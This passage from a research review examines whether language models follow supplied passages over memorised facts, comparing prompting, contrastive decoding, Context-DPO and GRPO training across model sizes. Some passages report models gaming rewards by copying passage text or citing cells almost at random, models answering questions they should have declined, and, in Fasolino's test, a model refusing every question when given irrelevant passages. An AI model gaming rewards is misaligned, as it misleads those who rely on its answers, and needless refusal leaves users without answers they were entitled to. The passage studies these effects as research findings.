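| Qwen3 8B | 83% | 39% | 18% |
| Qwen3 14B | 89% | 51% | 26% |
| Qwen3 32B | 90% | 48% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 30% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 30% | 29% |

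Every model did much worse on altered passages than on true ones, so the strict instruction did not stop memorised knowledge from interfering. Still, the two largest Qwen3 models followed altered passages more often than the four smaller ones, and the two Llama models did equally well. Huang and colleagues, also using ConFiQA passages, had found that faithfulness fell steeply with model size in Qwen2.5. The instruction may account for the difference, but the Qwen3 models are also a generation newer, and Zhang and colleagues did not test them without the instruction.

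Zhang and colleagues report one trend that seems to favour the argument from memorisation. When the passage lacked the answer, larger models in most families gave the true answer more often, and it must usually have come from memory. The researchers conclude that larger models are more likely to rely on memorised knowledge. The last column suggests a different reading. If a small model answers 50 of 100 such questions and gets 5 right, while a large one answers 30 and gets 15 right, the large model gives three times as many memorised facts but breaks the instruction less often. Llama 3.1 broke the instruction much less often at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

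Turning on reasoning mode made Qwen3 models of every size answer more of the questions they should have declined. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 34 to 56 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and treats "I don't know" as a mistake.

### Comparing scores with and without the source

Context-aware decoding leaves both the prompt and the parameters alone. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for each word, once with the source and once without, and combine the two scores for every possible next word:

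adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the source − α × score without it

The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for knowledge conflicts. In their example, the question is how many World Cups Argentina has won, and the source lists 1978, 1986 and 2022. An older model remembers two. With invented scores and α = 1, the calculation is:

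| | "Two" | "Three" | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the source | 6 | 2 | Two, by 4 |
| With the source | 5 | 4 | Two, by 1 |
| Adjusted | 2 × 5 − 6 = 4 | 2 × 4 − 2 = 6 | Three, by 2 |

With α = 1, the source's answer wins whenever including the source cuts the memorised answer's lead by more than half. If the lead had fallen only from 4 to 3, "Two" would still have the higher adjusted score. The method therefore can't help when the passage has no effect on the model's scores, only when it has already moved them towards the source's answer but not far enough for that answer to win.

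If larger models gained more from this correction, it would suggest that they process the passage but memorised knowledge then outweighs it. Shi and colleagues report that gains increased with size in OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, although their detailed results for the larger models are less consistent. The table shows how often answers exactly matched the planted answer in altered Natural Questions passages.

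| Models | Smaller, before and after | Gain | Larger, before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B and 30B | 18.8%, 36.9% | 18.1 | 14.7%, 29.0% | 14.3 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B and 20B | 19.1%, 41.2% | 22.1 | 16.1%, 36.8% | 20.7 |
| LLaMA 13B and 30B | 11.7%, 36.7% | 25.0 | 9.6%, 37.7% | 28.1 |
| FLAN-T5 3B and 11B | 71.4%, 73.3% | 1.9 | 73.0%, 77.1% | 4.1 |

The larger model gained more in two families and less in the other two. In OPT and GPT-Neo it was behind before the correction and further behind afterwards. Nor is all of the gain a victory over memory, because LLaMA 13B also improved from 22.3 to 33.6 per cent on unaltered passages. The most striking figures belong to FLAN-T5, the only instruction-tuned family of the four. It followed the altered passages over 70 per cent of the time with no correction at all, which neither size nor decoding achieved in the base models. (Its training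 had included Natural Questions.)

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) points out that running the model twice doubles the computation. The correction also multiplies every change the source makes to a word's score by 1 + α, including unwanted changes. With α = 1, it would double the effect that Kukreja and colleagues measured for random words. Shi and colleagues tested no model above 30 billion parameters, and the method needs the full list of next-word scores, which companies that sell access to large models generally do not share.

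### Training on pairs of answers

Context-DPO, the training method that Bi and colleagues published with ConFiQA, shows a model two responses to the same altered passage. The faithful response f reasons from the passage to the planted answer, and the stubborn response s reasons to the true one. Training reduces

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(f)/p₀(f)) − ln(p(s)/p₀(s))])

where p is a response's probability under the model being trained, p₀ is its probability before training, β is a constant and σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. It falls only if the faithful response gains ground on the stubborn one. The table gives the share of planted answers on ConFiQA's single-fact questions.

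| Model | Before | Bob's opinion, with an instruction | Fine-tuned on faithful responses only | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

Bi and colleagues report relative gains of 35 to 280 per cent, averaged over ConFiQA's three sets. Much of Qwen2's 280 per cent gain comes from one set, where its score rose from 10.0 to 54.9 per cent.

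Ordinary fine-tuning looks useless here, possibly because of how it was done. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on their own examples and raised its ConFiQA accuracy from 58 to 70 per cent, close to the 73 per cent they measured for Context-DPO. They also found that Context-DPO lowered the same model's score on *FaithEval* from 52.0 to 37.5 per cent, so training on ConFiQA's pairs doesn't seem to teach a model to rely on sources in general. All four models in the table have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so we can't tell from them whether the method closes a gap between model sizes.

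### Reinforcement learning for faithfulness

Si and colleagues' own method comes closest to showing that. It builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. Each answer's push is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If two of eight answers follow the passage, they earn 1 and the rest earn 0. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for the two faithful answers and −0.58 for the others. If all eight repeat the memorised answer, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

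The training set had 10,000 questions with passages that GPT-4o wrote around Wikidata facts, some of which were falsified. Rewarding only correct short answers taught models to copy parts of the passage even when the task called for full sentences. Si and colleagues therefore also had the model write a long answer, and rewarded that answer if the model could get the short answer from it without seeing the passage. The table gives accuracy before and after training.

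| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, altered passages | 61.0%, then 75.2% | 47.3%, then 87.4% |
| ConFiQA, true passages | 68.4%, then 83.5% | 61.4%, then 88.5% |
| Natural Questions, altered passages | 68.2%, then 76.4% | 64.3%, then 84.2% |
| *FaithEval* | 56.1%, then 70.5% | 51.6%, then 67.4% |

Before training, the larger model scored below the smaller one on all four tests. Afterwards it scored higher on three, and on ConFiQA's altered passages it went from 14 points behind to 12 points ahead. This is among the strongest evidence that training can undo the size effect, though it comes from one pair of models that differ in size by only a factor of two.

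As the second row shows, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model also trailed by 7 points on true passages, where memory and source agree, so about half of its deficit on altered passages may have had nothing to do with memory. It matched the expected answer word for word on only 0.8 per cent of true passages, so training may have corrected the form of its answers as well as improved its faithfulness.

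Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, trained models to answer questions about tables in steps and cite the cells that support each step. The models first imitated 1,000 worked answers by Claude Opus 4.5, which taught them little beyond the format. GRPO training then rewarded correct answers, valid and sparing citations, and above all faithfulness. A small separate model scored faithfulness as the probability that the cited cells imply the step.

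| Model | Faithfulness after imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.149 | 0.847 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.213 | 0.946 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.977 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.269 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.972 |

Faithfulness rose with model size in both families until it neared the maximum of 1. Without the faithfulness reward, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's faithfulness dropped to 0.031, but its answer accuracy hardly changed. A model can therefore answer well while citing cells almost at random.

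These scores somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the same small model supplied the reward and graded the final results. Some trained models had also cut their reasoning to a single step, which left fewer chances for error. *GRACE* (2026), which also rewards individual reasoning steps, uses one model for the reward and a different, larger one for grading. The results in *RSAT* support the view that larger models learn to read better, at least up to 8 billion parameters. But its tables contained no planted falsehoods, so the results don't show what happens when a cell contradicts something a model has firmly memorised.

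Context-DPO, *RSAT* and Zhang and colleagues' training experiments covered models of up to 8 billion parameters. Si and colleagues went up to 14 billion, as did Huang and colleagues when they silenced feed-forward layers. Knowledge-aware fine-tuning worked on the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, but that was in 2022. For large recent models, the published evidence is about prompt wording. For example, Jeripity Venkata instructed GPT-5.5 and four other models to use only the document provided. Their developers may well have used similar training to make them follow that instruction so reliably, but outsiders can't check.

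### What the remedies cost

Training a model to defer to its source mostly doesn't make it forget what it knows. Context-DPO changed the main score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with no source, by between −2.0 and +0.6 points. Si and colleagues' models also kept their closed-book accuracy.

A more serious problem is that a model can learn to answer every question, even when the passage doesn't contain the answer. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train models on different mixtures of passages with and without the answer. When every training passage contained the answer, both Llama models answered every question they should have declined. When none did, the models stopped answering altogether. An even mixture worked best, but only if each question appeared with both kinds of passage. In one run, the passages with answers came from a collection of multi-step questions and those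 without came from a collection of simple ones. Llama 3.1 8B then answered 63 per cent of the unanswerable multi-step questions and declined 62 per cent of the answerable simple ones, evidently because it had learned to tell the collections apart.

Si and colleagues' training passages all contained an answer, and one of their showcase examples may show the same problem. Asked what Greeks say when they break plates, the untrained model replied that the passages didn't specify. The trained model inferred "Opa!" from an episode of the sitcom *Three's Company*. They count this as an improvement, but a lawyer who needs answers to stay within what the source states might prefer the untrained model's reply.

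A strict instruction can also stop a model from using knowledge it still has. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B about well-known subjects. The model answered 83.7 per cent of questions correctly with no passages, and 77.6 per cent when given retrieved passages and told to use nothing else. With three true but irrelevant passages, it declined every time. The test had only 37 distinct questions, and the model ran at reduced precision. Zhang and colleagues' version of the same model, under a similar instruction, answered about half the questions it should have declined. This was probably because their passages were on the right subject and lacked only the key fact.

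Fasolino then falsified the retrieved passages. With all three altered, the model lost 72 per cent of the answers it had got right before, though the small sample leaves a range of 52 to 92 per cent. It repeated a planted detail in only 15 per cent of its responses and more often said that it lacked the information. A user who wanted the true answers would have done better without the documents. Methods that try to recover the true answer when a passage is misleading can restore only what the model already knows. On questions from *CONFLICTBANK*, the models in *When Context Misleads* (2026) knew between 39 and 61 per cent of the answers.
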